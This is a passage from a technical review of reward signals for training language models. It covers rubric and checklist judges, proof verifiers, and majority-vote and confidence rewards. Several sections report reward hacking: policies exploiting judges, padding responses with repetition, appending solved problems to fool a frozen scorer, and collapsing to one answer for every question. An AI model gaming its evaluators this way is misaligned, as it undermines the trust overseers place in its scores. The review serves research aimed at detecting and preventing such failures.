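| Reward | | 2.0/2.7 = 0.74 | 1.0/2.7 = 0.37 |

Response B could harm the patient but still gets half of response A's reward. If the other responses in its group scored lower, GRPO would make B more likely. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed weights, though it makes a low score harder to trace to a particular fault.

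### Rubrics and checklists in training

Gunjal and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. Two OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question from its reference answer, and a smaller one, GPT-4o-mini, graded the responses. Compared with training on a judge's score without a rubric, this gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is more independent evidence because that test has an answer key, whereas GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the final HealthBench test.

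Another HealthBench experiment helps separate the effects of the rubric and the reference answer. The trained model scored 23.9% when the judge saw neither, 31.7% when the judge saw the reference answer, and 32.0% when the judge had a rubric that a model wrote without the reference. With a model-written rubric based on the reference, the score was 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from human-written rubrics. So a model can write a rubric about as well as a person can if it has a good answer to work from. The rubric's weights mattered less, since removing the importance labels in another test raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

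Most everyday requests have no reference answer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), which derives its grading criteria from each request. For each of 130,000 real user requests, small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a model with 72 billion weights listed the ways a response could fail. The large model then graded two new responses on each item, averaging 25 scores to reduce noise. A program also checked mechanical items, such as whether the text contains three commas. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair.

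The table compares the result with those from two other ways of choosing the better response: the same large judge without a checklist, and Skywork, a reward model with 27 billion weights. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge without checklist | Skywork | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions, strict) | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench (detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
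| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (wins in general use) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (wins in general use) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Only RLCF had no losses on any benchmark, although its gain on IFEval was negligible and Skywork did far better on AlpacaEval. The judge without a checklist was the same model, so the difference between those two columns comes from the criteria. RLCF takes a lot of compute, as grading took about four days on eight high-end chips. It also trains a model on the judgements of one ten times its size, so it isn't self-improvement.

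Skywork was more accurate than the checklists at predicting which of two responses people prefer (98.1% against 88.5% on reasoning), but training with it produced a less dependable model. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

### A small amount of expert judgement

Experts can also shape a rubric directly. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment firm Vanguard wanted to train a small model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, giving the most weight (35%) to whether the rewrite kept the question's meaning. They checked the resulting judge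 against the experts' grades before using it for training.

Partial marks also gave GRPO more groups to learn from. A binary reward for finding the answer varied within only 6.5% of groups, while a graded search score combined with the rubric varied within up to 44.6%.

After training with the combined reward, searches found an answer in the first three passages for 74.0% of questions, compared with 68.0% after training with the hit-or-miss reward. Training with the graded search score alone reached 71.9%, so adding the rubric gained about two points. Searching with the original question, without rewriting it, also reached 71.9%. The test used general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions, not financial documents. The search score relied on known answers to recognise useful passages, so the experiment doesn't show what 100 expert grades can do alone.

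### How judges go wrong

A judge can reward features that have little to do with quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists a judge's preference for its own output and its sensitivity to the order of the responses. Gunjal and colleagues say that learned reward models tend to rely on length and formatting.

In the checklist experiments, training with Skywork raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 11.3 points, but by only 5.3 after a correction for response length. The same correction reduced the gain from RLCF from 2.7 points to 0.9. On Arena-Hard, however, a correction for style made both gains larger.

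A preference for familiar style is harder to detect, because a response can become more polished and better at the same time. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine models revised literary translations. Revision improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original, and it made the text more like the reviser's usual writing. A judge with the same preferences would tend to count all of these changes as improvements.

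Judges can also miss obvious faults. When Viswanathan and colleagues asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the large judge without a checklist gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, the same judge gave the jumble zero. The accompanying program gave it 100, so combining two imperfect checks can be safer than relying on either alone.

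Reinforcement learning makes such errors more serious because it searches for responses that score well. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton described what they called reward model over-optimisation: as a policy trains against a learned reward, the reward keeps rising but true quality eventually falls. Pan and colleagues explain that training moves the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores for these responses are less reliable.

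In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern with rubrics for short stories. The reward from a fixed rubric rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. They then trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Training on the full fixed rubric also made the writing more repetitive, and some stories contained stray words in other languages.

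The size of the gain depended on which model judged it. On one writing benchmark, stories from the model trained with a fixed rubric beat the original model's 61.1% of the time when GPT-5.2 judged, but only 51.7% of the time when Claude 4.5 Opus did.

### Comparing responses and changing the criteria

Rubric Curriculum RL, the defence that Motwani and colleagues propose, has two parts. First, the judge compares each story with every other story in its group, and the reward is the share of comparisons the story wins. The judge must pick a winner each time, whereas an absolute score can reach its maximum and stop distinguishing good stories from better ones. Second, a curriculum adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

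Suppose training has reached its fourth criterion and a group contains eight stories. A story that beats six of the other seven on the newest criterion and three of them on each of the older ones earns ½ × 6/7 + ½ × 3/7, or about 0.64.

The judge is a frozen copy of the model before training, so the method needs no stronger model. It relies on a generation-verification gap: the model must be better at judging answers than at producing them. Motwani and colleagues tested for this gap by having the model pick the best of several of its own stories. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time, and the advantage grew when there were more stories to choose from and when the model was larger.

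They trained a Qwen model with four billion weights, which continued to improve for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence of real improvement, although the annotators compared the method only with the untrained model and not with a fixed rubric. For that comparison there are automated judgements on FictionBench, a set of story prompts:

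| Training method | Wins against the original model (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5 |
| Curriculum, absolute scores | 55.7 |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6 |
| Curriculum and comparisons | 73.9 |

Most of the gain on stories came from comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the order of the criteria, the win rate ranged from 73.9% to 81.0%, so the order may matter more than it appears to in their table of methods.

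On HealthBench, the curriculum mattered more. The full method improved the score by 14.6%, against 13.4% for the curriculum with absolute scores and 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to check, so absolute scores already work fairly well. The judge assessed individual responses without outside help, but the researchers drew up the 13 criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote.

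Other defences are simpler. When early RLCF models began to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself, the researchers made a direct answer a criterion in every checklist. Adding programs to the judge raised the FollowBench score from 73.8% to 75.3%, but a model without earlier instruction training did better without them. Testing with judges from other model families, as Bansal and colleagues did, can reveal that the policy has learned to exploit the reward, but it doesn't correct the reward.

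### When the judge is the model itself

Two papers from 2024 describe attempts to improve the judge and the writer together. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, Yuan and colleagues had a model write several responses to each request, grade them, and train on its own preferences. The updated model then repeated the process. Meta-Rewarding Language Models added a step in which the model graded its own judgments, so that it could learn to judge better.

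The weakness is that the writer and the judge can make the same mistake. If a model forgets the appetizer when it solves the restaurant problem, it may forget it again when it grades the answer, and then give full marks to the wrong total of $96. Having the model check its own grading doesn't help if it forgets the appetizer a third time. Chen and colleagues conclude that models in self-rewarding loops end up exploiting their own judges, and Motwani and colleagues say that standard self-improvement methods stall or collapse at between 50 and 250 steps.

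Researchers have since put more effort into training the judge. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to produce answers with models trained only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. Across three models and six benchmarks, the two kinds of training produced similar accuracy. The models trained to judge wrote much shorter reasoning, perhaps because they had become better at recognising when a solution needed checking. Training a model to judge can therefore be useful in its own right, but it requires a source of correct verdicts.

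### A verifier for mathematical proofs

For written proofs, that source was a group of mathematicians. A proof in ordinary language has no final number to match, and a program like Lean can't check it until someone translates it into formal code. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check such proofs.

The DeepSeek researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had an existing model attempt them. Mathematicians graded a sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor gaps and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers then trained a verifier to describe the flaws in a proof and predict the mathematicians' grade. The verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' grade and s′ is the predicted grade.

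Under this reward, the verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the flaw. To prevent this, the researchers had mathematicians also grade the verifier's written analyses, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. That rise is weak evidence by itself, because the meta-verifier's score was both part of the reward and the measure of improvement.

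The prover came next. It writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof, and its reward is

R = 0.76 R_proof + 0.24 R_assessment

provided that the response has the right format. R_proof is the verifier's grade. R_assessment is high when the prover's grade for itself matches the verifier's grade and the meta-verifier accepts its reasons. A prover that writes a worthless proof and awards itself full marks gets nothing, whereas one that admits the proof is worthless and correctly explains why gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The prover therefore has a reason to look for flaws and repair them before it finishes.

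As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every flaw it reported. A proof with enough confirmed flaws received the lowest grade the verifier had given it, and a proof in which repeated checks found no real flaw received 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to mathematicians or dropped them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. It can produce better labels than a single run of the verifier because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. But if every run misses the same flaw, the bad proof enters the training data as a correct one. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

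For the final test, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results, so the scores don't depend on the verifier. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. A learned judge can evidently support training on difficult proofs, at least when experts have trained it to recognize flaws.

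### Learning to verify from reference solutions

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) studies a loop in which a generator writes a solution, a verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the generator revises. Experts do not grade the verifier's feedback. When the same untrained model was both generator and verifier, the verifier's scores rose from round to round but accuracy barely changed.

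A model that can't find the error in an attempt can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. Wu and Raghunathan therefore use self-distillation, described in the previous section, to train a verifier to criticise an attempt as it would if it could see the reference solution. They also reward the verifier, using the answer key, for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

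A Qwen model with eight billion weights was tested on mathematics problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On science questions that the model had failed in every earlier attempt, accuracy was 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. Training the verifier only to give correct verdicts helped much less on mathematics, which suggests that learning to explain the error matters.

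The trained verifier needs no reference solutions when it is used, but the method still depends on outside verification because people or other systems had to supply the solutions and answers it learned from. The training and test problems came from the same collections, so it is still unclear whether the verifier can judge problems far beyond those solutions.

Wu and Raghunathan also used the verifier's feedback when training the generator. They started with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. Its first-attempt accuracy on the hard mathematics problems, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, while the same amount of additional RLVR produced no gain.

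In a variant without reference solutions, the generator gave feedback on its own attempts and did nearly as well. Its first-attempt accuracy across both difficulty levels rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. After 20 rounds of revision, the gap was wider, at 39.4% compared with 43.3%. In both versions, the feedback only helped the generator find a better solution, and the answer key still determined the reward.

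## Can a model learn from its own agreement and confidence?

A model can learn from its own agreement and confidence, but the gains often don't last. Early in training, rewarding a model for matching its own majority vote, or for being confident, can raise accuracy about as much as rewarding it for correct answers. In longer runs on large sets of problems, models have usually become more consistent but less accurate. Researchers have found ways to delay this collapse, and adding a few correct answers can help more than adding many questions without answers.

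### Rewards from votes and probabilities

If maj(Y) is the most common final answer in a group of rollouts Y, the majority-vote reward for a rollout y is

r(y) = 1 if ans(y) = maj(Y), and 0 otherwise

TTRL and Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), which were developed at about the same time, both use this reward. SRT comes from *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025). Both methods take a new vote each time a question comes up in training, so the pseudo-label can change as the model does. R-Zero, in which a model also writes the problems, relies on majority votes too.

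Confidence rewards ignore the final answer and look at the probabilities behind each token. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards "self-certainty":

SC(y) = (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, p_t is the model's probability distribution for the token at position t, and U is a distribution that gives every token the same probability. KL measures how far apart the two are. Entropy minimisation rewards much the same thing with a different formula:

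r(y) = −(1/T) Σ_t H(p_t), where H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 50%, self-certainty is 0 and entropy is 0.69. If it gives them 90% and 10%, self-certainty rises to 0.51 and entropy falls to 0.33. Rewards for high self-certainty and for low entropy therefore both go up, whether or not the favoured token is correct. On the restaurant problem, a model that leaves out the appetizer with high confidence can get a higher reward than one that includes it with less confidence.

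### The first gains

*TTRL* reports large improvements from training on a benchmark's questions without the answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test. Gains were smaller in other model families. On the AIME, LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

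Shafayat and colleagues used SRT to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on different questions, from the AIME and AMC competitions, which makes the results more informative. The model's accuracy peaked at about double its starting level. On two of the training sets, SRT did as well as training with true answers.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Intuitor raised the model's GSM8K score from 67.3% to 79.2%, compared with 82.6% for GRPO with an answer key and 82.0% for GRPO with a vote. Surprisingly, training on mathematics alone with Intuitor also raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 9.3% to 15.3%, whereas GRPO with an answer key lowered it to 8.5%.

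Some of these gains probably came from learning to present an answer. Intuitor raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%, but before training the model produced repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format. Similarly, in one TTRL experiment, the starting model scored lower on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of middle difficulty (36.3%). Its responses to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, and training cut them to about 600.

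*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects published comparisons of training with and without an answer key. SRT achieved 55% to 100% of the gain from answer-key training across four models, and Intuitor achieved 76% to 111% across six.

### How a wrong vote gives useful rewards

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on the AIME, its majority vote was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. A wrong rollout correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the voted answer, even if the voted answer is also wrong, which *TTRL* calls a "lucky hit". The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the model's responses on average, so most wrong rollouts differed from the vote.

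The rewards are much less accurate on the restaurant problem. If the vote picks $96, the 40% of rollouts with that answer wrongly get 1, and the 35% with the correct answer, $108, wrongly get 0. Only the remaining 25% get the correct reward of 0. Even a high share of correct rewards can be misleading, because when the vote is wrong, every rollout that gets 1 has a wrong answer.

Models trained on majority votes have outperformed the original model's votes. On one set of competition problems, a vote over 1,024 responses from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8%, while the TTRL-trained version scored 68.1% with single answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *TTRL*, reports these figures. If training only moved the model's answer to each problem towards the original majority answer, accuracy couldn't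 exceed that of the original vote, so something the model learned on one problem must have helped with others.

### Why the favourite answer wins

He and colleagues also worked out what happens to a single problem when training keeps rewarding the vote. Suppose each round maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current policy π. The best new policy is

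π*(y) = π(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response that matches the majority has a reward of 1, so its probability is multiplied by e^(1/β) before the division by Z. Every other response is multiplied by 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, then Z cancels out of the odds:

p* / (1 − p*) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same constant. The table shows the restaurant problem with a constant of 2, assuming that $96 wins every vote.

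| Full updates | $96 (%) | $108 (%) | Other totals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| 1 | 57 | 25 | 18 |
| 2 | 73 | 16 | 11 |
| 3 | 84 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 91 | 5 | 4 |

If the right answer had started with 40%, the same updates would have raised it to 91%. Training makes the answer that the model already favors more likely, which He and colleagues call sharpening. According to their theorem, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1. The responses that give this answer keep their original probabilities relative to each other.

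One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the most common answer never changes, which is reasonable when the vote is large. In a test on four problems with 1,024 rollouts each, the most common answer stayed the same while its share grew from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps. But the main experiments used only eight rollouts per vote. On the restaurant problem, the correct answer, $108, would then get more votes than $96 about a third of the time at the start, so some runs could settle on it by luck.

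The other assumption, as the main text states it, is only that the majority answer's probability rises at every step, but a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update. The default training runs also had no penalty for moving away from an earlier policy, so the theorem describes the direction of training better than its speed.

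The paper's argument about confidence rewards is less complete. If more probable responses always get higher rewards, training makes them even more probable, which raises their rewards again. Self-certainty doesn't strictly satisfy this condition, although it also favours concentrated probabilities.

Simple self-distillation trains a model on its own responses without any verifier, vote or confidence score. If the responses are sampled from the model's ordinary distribution, training on them has no effect on average, because the model already produces each response about as often as it appears in the training data. Any systematic change has to come from sampling differently, for example by making improbable tokens less likely than usual.

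### From early gains to collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition-style mathematics problems from the DAPO collection. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on true answers across three competition benchmarks. Later, accuracy on the benchmarks fell even though the majority-vote reward kept rising.

They varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the size of each update and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Almost every setting eventually led to a decline. Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. Using more rollouts made the collapse come sooner, even though it should make a vote more reliable. Training failed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16, whereas runs with eight or fewer lasted for the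 whole pass. The drift penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

The five rewards they compared failed in three ways:

- **Gradual decline.** Accuracy fell slowly with majority voting and self-certainty, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.
- **Very short responses.** One reward was the probability of the whole response, which falls with every extra token, so the model learned to write too little.
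- **Repetition.** Two entropy rewards averaged confidence over all the tokens, so the model could raise the average by padding its responses with repeated text.

Shafayat and colleagues had seen a more extreme failure with SRT. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply. The trained model wrote a string of nearly random tokens and then gave the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the maximum reward because the model's answers to a question all match each other.

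He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their evidence supports only a strong tendency to collapse, with large differences between models. Self-certainty stayed stable with every number of rollouts they tried, although it produced little improvement. In a small model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout a run, while in a Qwen base model of the same size the share fell almost to zero by step 200.

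*TTRL* found that larger models gained more from training on their own majority votes, but in He and colleagues' longer runs, Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B. They suggest that a larger model learns the errors in its pseudo-labels faster.

### One problem at a time

To see whether training was correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using an entropy reward. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became more certain of its original answer.

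Training on one problem could still help with another. The model was trained separately on each of six problems for which the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. These were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were already good candidates for improvement.

The size of the training set made a large difference. Training on votes for 600 steps caused no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward and the accuracy diverged. The runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems were repeated with three random seeds. Training on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC was also stable, and it improved scores on the AIME too.

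Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this stability arises because the model learns nothing more from a problem once all its rollouts agree, and a small set soon reaches that point. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still disagree, and the model can easily remove that disagreement by giving every problem the same answer. Measurements by He and colleagues fit this account, since the model moved about twice as far from its original policy with 512 problems as with 32.

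One experiment trained the model on 32 problems for which the original majority vote was almost always wrong. The model soon learned to give the wrong answers consistently, yet its scores on the AIME and AMC improved, even though it can't have learned the correct solutions to those problems. Rewards unrelated to correctness can also raise the scores of Qwen models, so a gain on a benchmark doesn't show that the votes carried useful information.

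### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He and colleagues used this failure as a diagnostic. Their "model collapse step" is the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion to run RLVR on each.

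This could help a developer choose which model to train, though seven models is a small sample. Measuring the collapse step exactly as He and colleagues define it requires an answer key, because they define the accuracy of the rewards by comparing them with true rewards. They nevertheless say the test needs no true answers.

### Why wrong votes may cancel out

Wilson and colleagues argue that studying one problem at a time misses the main reason votes work. Training adds up the weight changes calculated from a whole batch of problems and applies them to one set of weights. In batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own rollouts caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote on the restaurant problem would therefore have little effect on the model's output on that problem. The effect of wrong votes depends on whether the errors from different problems push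 the weights in the same direction.

The mathematics is that of adding arrows. If B arrows have typical length s and average pairwise alignment ρ, the length of their sum is

‖Σv‖ = s √(B (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

Unrelated arrows (ρ = 0) largely cancel, so their sum grows only with √B, while the sum of arrows that share a direction eventually grows in proportion to B. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the updates from true answers had an alignment of about 0.022 on problems where the vote was right. At that alignment, 256 arrows of length 1 add up to a length of about 41. If 100 votes are wrong and their errors are unrelated, the errors add up to only 10. With an alignment of 0.045, they add up to about 23 and can seriously misdirect the update.

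Measured errors from majority voting were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. The next table compares several rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the last column, 1 means that the reward and the true answers push the model in the same direction on average, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward (%) | Agreement with the direction from true answers |
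|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| True rewards, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| True rewards, about 20% flipped according to response length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| True rewards, about 30% flipped according to response length | 31.4 | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | not applicable | 0.97 |
| Response length alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

The two rows with 20% of rewards flipped have very different effects because random mistakes mostly cancel out, while mistakes that always penalise long correct responses and reward short wrong ones do not. Majority voting also scored about 1 on four other Qwen and Llama models. Self-certainty did less well on two instruction-tuned Llama models, scoring 0.76 and 0.79 after the length adjustment.

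The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with votes and once with true answers. They tested it on difficult MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Of the 68 problems where the majority answer had been right, it became wrong on three.

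Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's errors can't generally be identified or corrected without external supervision. In this example, a single vote can't show that $96 is wrong. But practice on other word problems might teach the model to read every item on a bill, and the next vote might then favour $108.

Training on true answers still worked better. On all 500 problems, the accuracy of a 64-response majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes and to 84.5% after training on true answers. The accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with true answers. Training on votes therefore made the model give its most common answer more consistently, but did much less to make that answer correct more often.

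Wilson and colleagues studied only 26 steps, far fewer than in most of the runs that collapsed. Over nine of those steps, errors from voting accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. If a model gives one answer to every question, all problems share the same error, so it doesn't cancel. Both accounts can therefore be right if errors are mostly unrelated early in training and shared later.

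The two studies differ more on repetition. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when training repeats the same problems until errors build up, and they recommend fresh, varied problems. But the stable run by He and colleagues went through the same 32 problems 600 times. Neither study tested the other's explanation in its own setup.

### Slower labels and reworded questions

A frozen copy of the original model can supply the votes, so that the model in training can't change its own labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that this kept SRT stable and performed about as well as fresh votes. But Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for fresh votes.

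When Intuitor used a frozen copy of the model to measure self-certainty, the policy learned within about 100 steps to add an extra, already solved problem to its response. The extra text raised its score, and accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the policy prevented this. A frozen confidence score can be exploited this way because it rewards any text that the old model predicts confidently. A frozen vote is harder to exploit because the policy can't change the answer it has to match.

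*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of making agreement harder to fake. In the first, the model answers a question and a reworded version of it, and the majority answer to each version is used as the pseudo-label for the other. In the second, the pseudo-label is the majority answer from a teacher model that changes slowly. After each step, the teacher's weights become a weighted average of their old values and those of the model being trained, which contributes less as training goes on. A third version combines the two methods. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on the MATH problems.

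| Training reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Self-certainty | 80.2 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 15.7 |
| Entropy | 80.2 | 87.2 | 49.5 | 15.6 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Co-rewarding, reworded questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Co-rewarding, slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
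| Co-rewarding, both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

Co-rewarding beat the simpler methods on three of these tests but did slightly worse than all of them on the AIME, the hardest. Zhang and colleagues report that across their experiments it beat other methods without labels by an average of 3.3% and made training more stable. Rewording a problem can reveal that an answer depends on its wording, but it wouldn't help on the restaurant problem if the model left out the appetizer in both versions.

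Training on easier problems also delays collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept the one-third of DAPO problems on which the model's votes agreed most, which can be selected without an answer key. Training on this subset stayed stable for three passes and performed about as well as training on all of DAPO with true answers. The drawback is that the model practises mainly on problems where its answers already agree.

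*No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that confidence rewards improve base models at first but do little for models already trained to follow instructions. According to He and colleagues' summary, the paper attributes the early gains to learning the right output format, and the later losses to suppressing the uncertain transitional words that help a model reason. By Wilson and colleagues' tally, Intuitor raised the average score of one instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on two mathematics tests from 56.2% to 60.0%. Training with true answers raised it only to 60.4%, so the model or the training problems may have limited the gain more than the reward did.

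### Adding a check or a few answers

Another alternative to counting votes is to ask the model to check its work. A study by He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 7 and 25 and a target of 53, a solution is 4 × 7 + 25. The model can check a proposed expression with arithmetic alone, without the search needed to find one.

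Two Qwen3 base models wrote expressions, judged them as true or false, and trained on their own verdicts. They reached much higher accuracy than with an entropy reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy began exploiting its own judge. The rewards then recovered and settled at more than 50% correct, while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from above 60% accuracy to above 80%. It worked with either of two checking prompts, whereas the base model worked with only one.

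The description doesn't make clear how much the puzzle's true scoring program was used. He and colleagues say they used it to compute reward scores, then list self-verification as one of the three methods compared. If the program had set every reward, all the rewards would have been correct, so the model's verdicts must have affected the rewards. A verdict from the model being trained isn't outside verification, even when the check is easy, though they present self-verification as a step towards external rewards.

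A tool can supply evidence that the model doesn't control. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle as the restaurant problem, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes with each round. Its method checks the candidate answers with a tool, and the result can overturn the popular answer before training reinforces it.

A small amount of labelled data can also make self-training more reliable. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO with true answers and used it to stop training near peak performance. *TraPO* (2025) uses labelled problems in the training itself. It compares how the model's performance changes on labelled and unlabelled problems, and uses the pseudo-labels for unlabelled problems where the pattern is similar. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, it reached an average accuracy of 42.6%, compared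 with 38.3% for the best method that used 45,000 unlabelled problems and no true answers. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning directly from the 1,000 answers and how much came from choosing better pseudo-labels.

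## How wrong can a reward be and still raise scores?

A completely random reward can raise a model's score if the model already has useful habits or has seen the test questions. With other models or newer problems, most of the gain disappears. Random mistakes by a checker usually just slow learning, but a flaw that the model can learn to trigger can ruin training, even if it affects few responses at first.

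### Rewards from a coin flip

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on each of several rewards. The format reward went to any response with something in the final-answer box. The incorrect reward was used only on questions where the model's majority answer was wrong, and it went to responses that gave that wrong answer. The random reward was decided by a coin flip, regardless of the response. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

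| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
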